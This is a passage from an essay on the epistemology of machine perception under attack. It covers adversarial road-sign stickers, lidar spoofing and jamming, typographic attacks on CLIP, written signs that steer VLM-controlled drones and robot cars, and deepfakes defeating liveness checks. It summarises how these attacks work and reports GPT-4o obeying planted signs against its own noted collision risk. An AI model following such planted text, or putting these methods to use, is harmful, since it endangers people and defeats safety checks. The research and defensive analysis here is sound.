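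As with the insurer's "barn" reports, a system can be accurate overall but unreliable for one kind of report. Suppose that, of 1,000 signs, 100 are real 45 mph signs and 100 are stop signs with computed stickers. The system reads 98 of the real 45 mph signs correctly and 80 of the stickered stop signs as "45". It is right about 90% of all the signs, but only 98 of its 178 "45" reports (55%) are true. Its "stop" reports remain almost as reliable as before, because this attack removes true ones without adding false ones.

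No single description seems right for every purpose. When judging a user's belief, it makes sense to count the cases that the user cannot tell apart from this one, in the places where the user relies on the system. The street then matters for someone who drives there daily, and the separate rate for "45" reports matters for anyone who can read the display. The conditions of the network's training are a better guide to whether it is working as it should, and later vandalism of signs doesn't change those conditions.

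### A stickered sign and a clean one nearby

A hypothetical passenger can see a car's display but not the road. On a street where four in ten stop signs have adversarial stickers, the car passes a stickered stop sign and displays "45", then passes a clean one and displays "stop". The passenger believes the display both times.

On simple reliabilism, neither belief is warranted if we count all the readings on the street, but both are if we count all the readings in the city. The two beliefs differ in warrant only if the readings are grouped more narrowly, by output or by the state of the sign. On Goldman's normal-worlds account, both are warranted, because people generally believe that road signs are legible and that such systems can read them.

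Safety gives a different result here than in the fake-barn case, because a façade produces the same belief as a barn, while the stickers change what the passenger believes. The "45" belief is false, so it is not safe. The clean stop sign could easily have had stickers on it, but then the display would have read "45" and the passenger would not have believed there was a stop sign. The "stop" belief is therefore safe by Beddor's formulation. The unsafe true belief on this street is the one a passenger forms from a genuine 45 sign. If the attacker also put up false stop signs of the kind Ma and colleagues made, the "stop" belief would be unsafe too. Some philosophers require a safe method to avoid nearby errors of every kind, and by that standard the "stop" belief is already unsafe.

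Plantinga's added condition on local circumstances follows the same pattern if we read it as a safety condition, as Graham does. The false belief has no warrant in Plantinga's sense, but the belief about the clean stop sign can have it.

Burge's theory allows warrant for both beliefs, provided the system reads signs reliably in the conditions it learned in. The stickers are on the sign and don't alter the network, so this is a clearer case of abnormal surroundings than an edited file. On Graham's theory, the "45" report has only the first grade of warrant. The "stop" report has both grades, because the vandalism of the neighbouring signs didn't affect how the camera and the network handled this one. Stickers chosen to defeat the system seem to be abnormal conditions however familiar they look, because the system never became reliable among them. Someone could argue that stickers are normal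 conditions if the training photographs included signs with ordinary graffiti.

On an internalist view, the passenger is warranted in both beliefs because the display looks equally trustworthy each time. The driver, however, can look up and see the word "STOP", which the stickers leave legible and which people mostly rely on to recognize the sign. For the passenger, a defeater would have to come from another source, such as a news report that vandals in the area are making cars read stop signs as 45 mph signs. That report would be a good reason to doubt "45" but hardly any reason to doubt "stop".

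## Sensors fed false signals

Stickers make a car misread a real sign. Other attacks make it react to an object that isn't there or miss a real one. These attacks differ in how much of the sensor's output is still accurate.

Many self-driving cars carry a lidar as well as cameras. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time $t$, the distance to the surface is

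$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 267 nanoseconds puts the surface 40 metres away. A simple lidar cannot tell its own echoes from other light of the same wavelength, so if somebody else's pulse arrives after 133 nanoseconds, it registers a surface at 20 metres.

| Deception | True at the sensor | False about the scene |
|---|---|---|
| A wall painted to look like a road | Light from a real surface reached the camera | The road continues |
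| A pedestrian projected onto the road | Light in the shape of a person reached the camera | A person is standing there |
| Laser pulses fired into a lidar | Light reached the receiver | The light is an echo from an object |
| Electromagnetic interference in a lidar | A signal appeared in the circuits | Light caused the signal |

The last two rows show injected signals. A recorded video fed to an identity check in place of the camera's picture is also an injected signal. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes the kind in the last row, in which interference affects a lidar's receiving circuit, its monitoring sensors or the parts that steer its beam. Real surfaces can also fool a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using plane mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which made a driving program detect objects that weren't there or miss ones that were.

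Burge denies warrant to beliefs that depend on an intrusion into the perceptual system. A painted wall is just an unusual object on a road, and a stray laser pulse enters the lidar the way light normally does, so neither is an intrusion. Interference in the lidar's circuits is more like an experimenter stimulating a toad's brain. If the lidar is part of the perceptual system, the false report this interference causes lacks even Graham's first grade of warrant. If the system begins with the software that receives the lidar's data, the report still has that grade, because the software is working normally on bad input.

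### The painted wall

In March 2025 the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y towards a Styrofoam wall painted to look like the road and sky around it. According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, the car was using Autopilot, Tesla's camera-based driver assistance, and went through the wall at 40 mph. A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of the wall.

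Critics soon disputed the test. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) lists three problems: Autopilot was apparently off for parts of the video, Rober used several takes, and Luminar, the lidar company that provided the Lexus, promoted the result. One critic quoted by The Express Tribune said that nothing was switched on when the car hit the wall. Electrek reported that Autopilot was active until it disengaged itself less than a second before the crash. Both could be right about the moment of impact. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres in a second, so if Electrek is right, Autopilot was still driving when the car came too close to stop.

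The test was also a poor comparison of sensors, because the two cars ran different software. A repeat by another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, is more informative. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports that Paul used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced program, on every run. An older Model Y never detected the wall, and Paul had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with newer cameras and software showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself each time. MotorBiscuit adds that the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening, so the light may have helped.

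The Cybertruck has no lidar either, so a camera can supply enough evidence to detect such a wall, at least in some conditions. Some of this evidence comes from movement. Suppose the wall is 60 metres ahead and the painting includes a tree that should be 200 metres away. After the car has driven 20 metres, everything in the painting looks 50% larger, whereas a real tree at that distance would look only 11% larger. A single frame may perfectly match an open road, but the next second of video does not. The older car's "road clear" is therefore more like a belief that someone keeps while evidence against it builds up than like the driver's belief about a barn façade seen once from a passing car.

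### Projected phantoms

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, fooled cars with images of objects that weren't there. They tested Tesla's Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 mph. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital screen, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The sign needed to appear for only 125 milliseconds, so a driver could easily miss it. The Mobileye gave false notifications about projected signs.

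Nassi and colleagues think the Model X probably braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had detected nothing. If so, the braking does not show that the system took the phantom for a person. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Like the rabbit that runs from harmless noises, it will mostly brake for nothing, and that may be the right way to drive. The car could therefore have been right to brake even if it was not warranted in reporting a pedestrian.

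Here too, the camera's picture contained evidence of the deception. As a countermeasure, Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to tell phantoms from real objects by their light, context, surface and apparent depth. Combined, the networks had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

A second sensor is a useful check only if its reading would differ between the real object and the fake. A lidar would therefore have helped more with the pedestrian than with the stop sign. It would have measured flat road where the camera showed a person, but a stop sign and an advertising screen are both flat.

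### False echoes at speed

At the NDSS security symposium in 2024, Sato and colleagues presented an attack that floods a lidar with pulses until it loses the real echoes. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues report in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) that the attack removed objects from the output of most of the newer lidars tested. It had a range of 10 metres and little effect on lidars with pulse fingerprinting, which send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes separated by the expected interval.

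A year later, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the lidar on a moving car from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a detector processed the lidar's data. The team used the earlier attack on the Livox Horizon lidar and a new one on the AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attacked runs it lists were at 60 km/h.

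| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The Horizon results are strong, because the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was almost within 20 metres, its braking distance at that speed. The 50% in the last row for the AT128 is much weaker evidence, since the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. As with OpenPilot, the detector's reports at that distance had little warrant even before the attack.

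Sato and colleagues also attacked a self-driving vehicle at low speeds. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car, whereas without the attack it had stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall created by injected echoes and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Creating the false wall required the vehicle to have an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern.

Nonaka and colleagues have since designed a chip that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them. For each measurement $k$, the lidar picks a random interval $\Delta t_k$ and a random ratio of strengths $r_k$. It accepts a returning pair, with measured values $\Delta\hat{t}$ and $\hat{r}$, only if

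$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. In effect, the lidar asks whether its own pulse caused the light it received, which is a question about the distal cause that the time of arrival alone could not answer.

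In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, none of the measurements survived an attack without the check, while 73% survived with it. The researchers applied the check to recorded data, so they have yet to show it working live. They also note that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

### Disagreement as a defeater

When the camera shows an open road and the lidar shows a surface 30 metres ahead, each reading is a defeater for the belief based on the other. Philosophers call a defeater *rebutting* if it is evidence that the belief is false, as both readings are here. A defeater is *undercutting* if it is evidence that the belief's source is unreliable on this occasion, such as an alarm that someone is jamming the lidar. The alarm removes the warrant for a lidar-based belief that nobody is ahead, without giving any reason to think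 that somebody is.

Such an alarm seems feasible. Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise the random scatter of points that jamming produces. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) stresses that the false points look like real ones and that almost nothing of the original scene remains in them. Both claims can be true, because software could recognise the scatter as a whole even if it couldn't tell any single false point from a real one. But this would reveal only that the system has lost its view. The 2026 paper proposes recovering the scene from a fuller record of the returning light.

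A small calculation shows what a second sensor can add. Suppose there is a pedestrian on a stretch of road in 1 moment out of 100. The camera and the lidar each report a pedestrian 95% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there isn't, and their errors are independent. If only the camera reports a pedestrian and there is no lidar, the probability that someone is there is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.49$$

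If both sensors report one, the probability that it is there rises to 99%, because false reports coincide in only 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, of the empty moments.

Now suppose that in a share $s$ of the empty moments, something makes both sensors report a pedestrian. Let $q$ be each sensor's rate of false reports the rest of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^2$$

With $s$ at 1 in 500, and $q$ at 0.8% to keep each sensor's total false rate at 1%, this comes to 0.00206, about 21 times the figure for independent errors. Testing either sensor alone would not reveal the change. A third sensor would help little if the same cause affected it, because the rate of false agreement could not fall below $s$.

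| Evidence | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Camera reports one, no lidar | 49% |
| Both report one, independent errors | 99% |
| Both report one, shared cause in 1 of 500 empty moments | 82% |
| Camera reports one, working lidar does not | 5% |
| Camera reports one, lidar known to be jammed | 49% |

The last two rows show that a system must work out why its sensors disagree. If a lidar detects nothing, that is strong evidence against the camera's detection when the lidar is working, but no evidence either way when it is jammed. A system that treats both cases alike will ignore a real pedestrian when an attacker jams the lidar to hide one. (If attackers mostly jam lidars when there is something to hide, the true figure is above 49%.) Even 5% is a good reason to slow down, which Sato and colleagues recommend when a system is unsure. Slowing down also gives the sensors time to take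 more readings.

The system first has to detect that its sensors disagree. Some systems detect objects separately from each sensor's data and then compare the results. Others merge the camera and lidar data first and look for objects only in the merged data, so there may be no separate results to compare.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied a shared cause in a system of the second kind. They edited 400 recorded road scenes, adding a picture of a car or pedestrian to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The system detected the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). They assumed that an attacker could produce both signals in the right place at the right time, which would be difficult on a road. The result doesn't show how much the sensors' agreement mattered without a comparison with the same scenes when only one sensor's data had been altered.

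Sato and colleagues think that combining sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, is far from a sufficient defence. Their self-driving test is weak evidence for this, because the vehicle seems to have detected obstacles with lidar alone. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) emphasise that a sensor's error is dangerous only if it persists through fusion and later processing. They think it is still hard to make modern equipment detect a false object within 5 metres. A false object farther away may still be dangerous if it is moving and the system predicts that it will cross the car's path.

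A second sensor can restore warrant if its errors have different causes from the first sensor's and the system uses the disagreement between them. If the lidar shows a wall and the car withdraws "road clear" as a result, the new belief that something blocks the road rests on the lidar's reliability. If jamming has only removed the lidar's view, any warrant has to come from the camera, with all its weaknesses.

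### Less than a vat

Like the deceived perceiver described earlier, a brain in a vat has no independent second sensor. The same computer supplies sight, touch and hearing, so agreement between them doesn't show that any of them is accurate, and adding more senses wouldn't help. By contrast, a roadside attacker usually controls only part of one sensor's view for a few seconds. On one fingerprinted lidar, Sato and colleagues removed 96% of the points across a window 20 degrees wide but only 38% across 60 degrees.

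An attacker may be unable to affect other sensors. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false points into lidar scans to mislead vehicles that locate themselves by matching successive scans. Their defence compares the resulting position with an estimate from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion and receive no light. The defence detected the attacks and reduced the error in position.

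The car therefore often has evidence of the deception, though it may not use it. Under Goldman's early version of reliabilism, even a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have prevented the belief. Unlike the victim in the vat, a car that reports a pedestrian while ignoring a working radar apparently has such a process, so its report could be unjustified even though its camera is usually right.

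The result depends on what evidence counts as available to the car. The older Model Y had no lidar, and perhaps no software able to notice that the painted tree was growing too fast in the camera image. If so, its report of "road clear" could be justified, while the same report from a car that ignored its own lidar would not be. We judge people similarly, since someone who has no witness to ask is less at fault than someone who ignores one in the room. This standard does seem to reward poor equipment, and the buyer of the Model Y can still reasonably complain that the car should have had a way to check its cameras.

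## Written words that change what a model reports seeing

Researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper note with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and showed it to CLIP, the company's model for matching pictures with text. CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this a typographic attack. It requires only pen and paper, and people can easily see the note.

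### How a word comes to count as the thing

CLIP has a vision side, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a language side, which does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and text from the internet, so that a picture's numbers would match its own caption's numbers better than those of other captions. A photograph of an iPod's box probably has the word "iPod" both on the box and in the caption, so a vision side that can read will find the right caption more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI blames this joint training for the way written words can mislead CLIP.

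Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP, which they call multimodal neurons, that each respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had described a human brain cell that responded to both the actress Halle Berry and her written name. Another CLIP neuron responds to piggy banks and dollar signs. When the researchers printed dollar signs over photographs of other things, a classifier built on CLIP labeled them "piggy bank" 36% of the time. The word "trash" led it to output the label "waste container" 95% of the time.

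To classify a picture, CLIP scores it against a list of captions and picks the highest. Leaving out some processing, the score for a picture $x$ and a caption $t$ is

$$s = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

Suppose "apple" and "iPod" are directions at right angles, and the fruit adds 3 units along the first while the note adds 4 along the second. The picture's vector then has length 5, so it scores 3/5 = 0.6 for "apple" and 4/5 = 0.8 for "iPod". The apple still contributes its 3 units, but the note contributes more. A caption halfway between the two directions would score 0.99, and "an apple with a note saying iPod" might lie roughly there. The list had no such caption, and users later found that better-worded captions prevent many of these mistakes.

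### Handwritten notes

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes for *SCAM*, each with an everyday object beside a sticky note bearing an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the word covered. Models had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. The word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models of CLIP's type. The table shows results for one of these models and for several that answer in words.

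| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP chose the written word in two-thirds of the photographs, which is much worse than guessing. Both LLaVA models use this version of CLIP to process images, but the one with the larger language model was much less affected by the notes. A good language model therefore seems able to make up for some of CLIP's weakness. Among the CLIP-type models, accuracy with the word visible varied with training data but not noticeably with size. One design scored between 68% and 92%, depending on the pictures it was trained on.

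The evidence on the frontier models of 2026 is less direct than the evidence on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes attacks meant to draw harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT models, and the most effective ones put harmful text inside images. Text in a picture can still influence these models, but these results don't show how often it would make them misname an object such as an apple.

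### The components that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of CLIP that passes on the written word. CLIP's image encoder updates a summary of the picture at each layer, and they fitted probes to that summary. At the last layer, a probe could identify the word more than 99% of the time. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers, while information about the object built up gradually. Attention heads move information between parts of the picture and the summary, and the jump came just after a few heads whose attention was concentrated on the areas with writing.

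Switching off some of these heads, at most about a tenth of the total, raised accuracy by up to 22 points on photographs with misleading words. Accuracy on the same kind of photographs without added words fell by less than 1 point. Hufe and colleagues could also make the attack stronger or weaker by changing how much these heads attended to the picture. The network therefore uses the information the probe found.

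Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without using labelled pictures. The pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, whereas those that activate a reading feature may have nothing in common except some text. When the researchers turned the reading heads away from the picture, the average accuracy of five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacked photographs, and from 55% to about 70% on two others. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1 point. It fell by only 0.2 points if they intervened only when a head responded unusually strongly, but some of the gain on attacked photographs was then lost. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues reported that a similar method also helped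 larger models that answer questions about pictures.

Removing the word's influence brings back the right answer, so the network must still contain a good deal of information about the object during an attack. But a model without its reading heads can no longer make much use of words that are true. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that takes instructions in words. Instructing it to ignore text made it more resistant to these attacks, and a different instruction could direct it to the text.

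### Signs that steer machines

Some robots and vehicles use a vision-language model to decide what to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed such systems signs with written instructions or false descriptions. They designed the signs on one set of scenes and tested them on another. With GPT-4o in control, a drone's landing program chose a crowded rooftop over an empty one 71% of the time. A driving program gave the command the attacker wanted 82% of the time, and a search program accepted the wrong car as the police car it was looking for 91% of the time. Without the signs, these errors occurred at most about 2% of the time.

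The researchers also placed a small robot car behind another one, so it should have stopped. GPT-4o sent it ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the robot in front and 92.5% with a sign to one side. With signs in the same two positions, InternVL, an open model, sent it ahead in 54% and 42% of cases. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o followed more signs because it reads better.

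The sticky notes had lowered GPT-4o's score by only 3 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had optimised the signs, whereas the notes carried arbitrary words. Drivers should also obey most signs, but a note is no reason to call an apple something else. A model that names objects correctly despite misleading labels may therefore still follow written instructions it should ignore.

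### The right word and the wrong conclusion

When a small perturbation made Qwen3-VL report a cat, people could see nothing in the photograph that suggested a cat. The apple, by contrast, does have the word "iPod" on it, and CLIP has in a sense registered the word correctly.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested whether the meaning of such words matters or only their appearance. They used 600 pairs of pictures and questions with two open models, which were right 89% of the time on clean pictures and 57% with misleading text. Blurring the text, rotating it, changing its font and similar changes raised accuracy only to 65%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 87%. The notes in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs also came from nine people with different handwriting and phones. When a response stays the same through such changes in appearance, this constancy is evidence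 that it tracks the word on the paper and not just some pattern of pixels.

It is harder to say whether CLIP's internal state is wrong about the apple. A neuron that responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider" might mean "something to do with spiders", in which case it responds correctly to a note that says "spider". Goh and colleagues compare these neurons to the topic features of language models, which fits this reading. So does CLIP's training, since "iPod" is a reasonable caption for a photograph where that word is prominent. On Millikan's theory, the error may occur only when somebody uses the caption to decide what the object is.

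But the attention-head experiments suggest that the network carries information about the word and the object by partly separate routes. If so, the reading and the recognition can both be accurate, and the mistake comes from how the network combines them. People also read words involuntarily, and they are slower to name the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP makes many errors on this task, and they point out that it cannot slow down when a task is harder.

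### Is the note testimony?

People form many of their beliefs from labels. Suppose a jar of white crystals is equally likely to contain salt or sugar, and 99% of kitchen labels are right. Someone who reads "salt" on the jar should be 99% confident that it contains salt. Now suppose an apple has a note on it that reads "iPod", and its appearance favours "apple" over "iPod" by a million to one. Even if such notes are right 99% of the time, the odds are still about 10,000 to 1 that it is an apple. A reasonable observer would believe the label on the jar but not the note on the apple, because the apple's appearance is a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that what the note says is false.

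The note may not be testimony. Philosophers who follow Thomas Reid think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, while those who follow David Hume think we first need evidence that the speaker is reliable. Both views concern assertions, but a note beside an apple could be a shopping reminder or a joke, and nobody has told the observer that the apple is an iPod. CLIP doesn't account for this, because the word adds to the score for "iPod" regardless of why it was written.

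Newer models are a little more selective, and Lu and colleagues found that text affected the answer mainly when it was relevant to the question. Their defence makes two copies of the picture, replaces the suspect text in each with a different irrelevant word, and changes the model's answer only if both copies produce the same new one. Across four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by attacks and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. The defence works when the rest of the picture is enough to answer the question. It probably wouldn't catch a false label on a jar of sugar, since nothing else in the picture could show what the jar contains.

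The false police car is more like the jar. Burbano and colleagues' search program did not confirm that a police car belonged to the right department, because the car had no identifying markings, but it then accepted a civilian car that had the department's name on it. Most people recognise a police car by its lettering, so a reasonable observer might make the same mistake, just as they might mistake a well-painted mule for a zebra.

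The robot car's decision was much harder to justify. In its explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it took the sign to suggest that it was "safe to move forward". A person would be unlikely to drive into a stationary lorry because of a sign on its tailgate. A model's explanation may not show what caused its decision, but this one does show that the model had detected the danger. In another scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, then drove on when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. It is hard to explain that change as a sensible weighing of the sign against the pedestrians.

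An observer might also doubt a sign because it looks home-made, which would be an undercutting defeater. Models may be bad at noticing this. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that could read text almost perfectly and found all of them poor at recognising font styles.

### The system's warrant and the user's

If we treat CLIP's "iPod" as a belief, it can have Graham's first grade of warrant, because words in photographs usually appear with the things they name. This kind of error can also happen without an attacker. If the insurer's barn network were built on CLIP, it might report a barn when a customer photographs a house with "The Old Barn" on the gate. Like other ordinary errors, that report could have both grades of warrant.

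Goldman's condition about ignoring another reliable process counts against the robot car but not against CLIP. CLIP contains information about the apple but has no way to use it separately from the word, and researchers had to switch off the reading heads themselves. In the robot car, GPT-4o had already mentioned the possible collision, so its conclusion that it was safe to proceed was unjustified, even if following signs is reliable on most roads.

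A user who receives only the word "iPod" is in the same position as the clerk who sees only "barn". If the user also opens the photograph, they can see why the model went wrong, and this gives them a reason to be careful with its reports on other pictures that contain writing.

Being able to see the writing matters most when the user cannot judge the object directly. Hufe and colleagues tested a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, and found that misleading words in the pictures lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points. A doctor who cannot tell from the photograph whether a lesion is malignant can still see that somebody has written "benign" on it. Unlike a perturbation too faint to see, the writing gives the doctor a reason to doubt the model's report and examine the patient some other way, although it does not show that the lesion is dangerous.

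## Deepfakes at identity checks and as photographic evidence

Anyone who opens the picture can see a misleading note, but the maker of a deepfake wants it to pass the same inspection. A person who relies on a system's report may therefore be no more able than the system to notice that something is wrong. This matters for remote identity checks, software that tries to detect fakes, and photographs offered as evidence.

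### Matching a face and testing for life

Someone who opens a bank account on a phone usually photographs an identity document and then takes a picture or short video of their own face. The bank's software checks the document and compares the two faces with a face matcher, which turns each face into a list of numbers, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. If the lists are similar enough, the matcher accepts the faces as the same person. Raising the required similarity keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest customers.

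A photograph of the customer would pass this comparison, so the software also runs a liveness test to check whether a living person is in front of the camera. In an active test, the user has to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the picture.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used the patterned spectacles mentioned earlier to attack the matching itself. The woman wearing them was in front of the camera, but the network misidentified her. An attacker with a good mask, recording or deepfake doesn't need the matcher to make a mistake, because the face in the picture does look like the face on the document.

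An attacker can show a deepfake to the camera, which is known in the international standard as a presentation attack. The attacker can also replace the camera's feed with a prepared video, much as interference can put a signal into a lidar's circuits. A liveness test can look for the edges and flat surface of a printed photograph, but a substituted video may have neither, and the best evidence against it may be in the phone or the connection rather than the picture.

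Most published tests cover only presentation attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for the US standards institute NIST. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm made many errors on some other kinds of attack. Descriptions of all the attacks were already public, so developers could have prepared for them.

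The US Department of Homeland Security later ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested each stage of the check separately. Matching went best, with 10 of 16 matchers meeting all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Liveness tests did worse. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems kept accepted attacks within the limit, but only one of 12 passive systems did. The table shows three of the better systems.

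| Liveness test | Attacks accepted | Honest users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed (active) | 0% | about 6% |

These rates depend on which attacks and which impostors the testers included. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every attack in one of the test's three classes but did not meet the overall limit. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median face matcher accepted the wrong person about 11 times as often when the two people were demographically similar as when the testers paired them at random. A thief who can choose among stolen documents will choose one with a similar face, so the higher rate is the relevant one for a bank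 that expects thieves.

Suppose one applicant in 100 is an attacker whose fake always passes the matcher, and the liveness test has Idemia's error rates. About 1 in 2,900 accepted applicants is then an impostor, so acceptance is good evidence that an applicant is genuine. Rejection is poor evidence of fraud, because 83% of rejected applicants are honest. Now suppose a fifth of the attackers replace the feed and the liveness test misses all of them. The share of impostors among accepted applicants rises to about 1 in 420, even though the test's measured error rates are unchanged.

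### The right face but nobody there

Suppose an attacker uses a deepfake of Ana Ruiz to open a bank account in her name. The software accepts her document and her face, so a bank officer believes that she opened the account. The software correctly matched the face in the video to the one on the document. The only error is the further conclusion that she was there. Similarly, an expert can correctly identify the handwriting in a letter without showing that the writer is in the room.

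The matcher's report can therefore be well warranted even here, because it came from a process that compares faces reliably, and it is accurate about the two pictures. The warrant fails at the step from "same face" to "this person is here now", for a reason that depends on the attack. If someone wears a mask, the liveness test gives a false report about a real object in front of a working camera. That report can still have Graham's first grade of warrant, provided masks are outside the conditions in which the test became reliable. If someone has replaced the feed, the liveness test may correctly report that the video shows a moving, living face. The mistake is then the assumption that the video came from the phone's camera, which neither program checks.

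A bank can reasonably assume, without checking, that a video feed is intact as long as it has no cause for doubt. Once it learns that attackers replace feeds, it has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that a match supports accepting the applicant. The bank then needs some evidence that the feed is intact, which a better face matcher would not provide.

The bank's overall record would not reveal the weakness either. If one applicant in 100 is an attacker, a check that accepted everybody would be right 99% of the time, just as Vandenburgh's model is usually right when it declares every patient free of a rare disease. The officer's belief about an honest applicant would then be true mainly because most applicants are honest. The check gives the officer a reason specific to this applicant only if it would respond differently to an impostor.

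### Detectors and material in circulation

One remedy is a second network that detects fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The researchers compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows four of the nine openly available detectors they tested on one medium at a time. The last column gives the AUC after the researchers trained the detector on 60% of the new material and tested it on the rest.

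| Detector | Original test sets | Material from 2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

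The drop from the second column to the third probably overstates how badly detectors do on everything that circulates. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether the items were real, so hard cases are overrepresented in the collection. Chandra and colleagues also say that detectors fall short of human analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more, but they base that figure on how often their own labellers agreed with each other. The labellers also searched for original sources and read fact-checkers' articles, while the detectors had only the file.

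Other tests have found the same weakness. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one set of deceptive images on which leading detectors do little better than chance.

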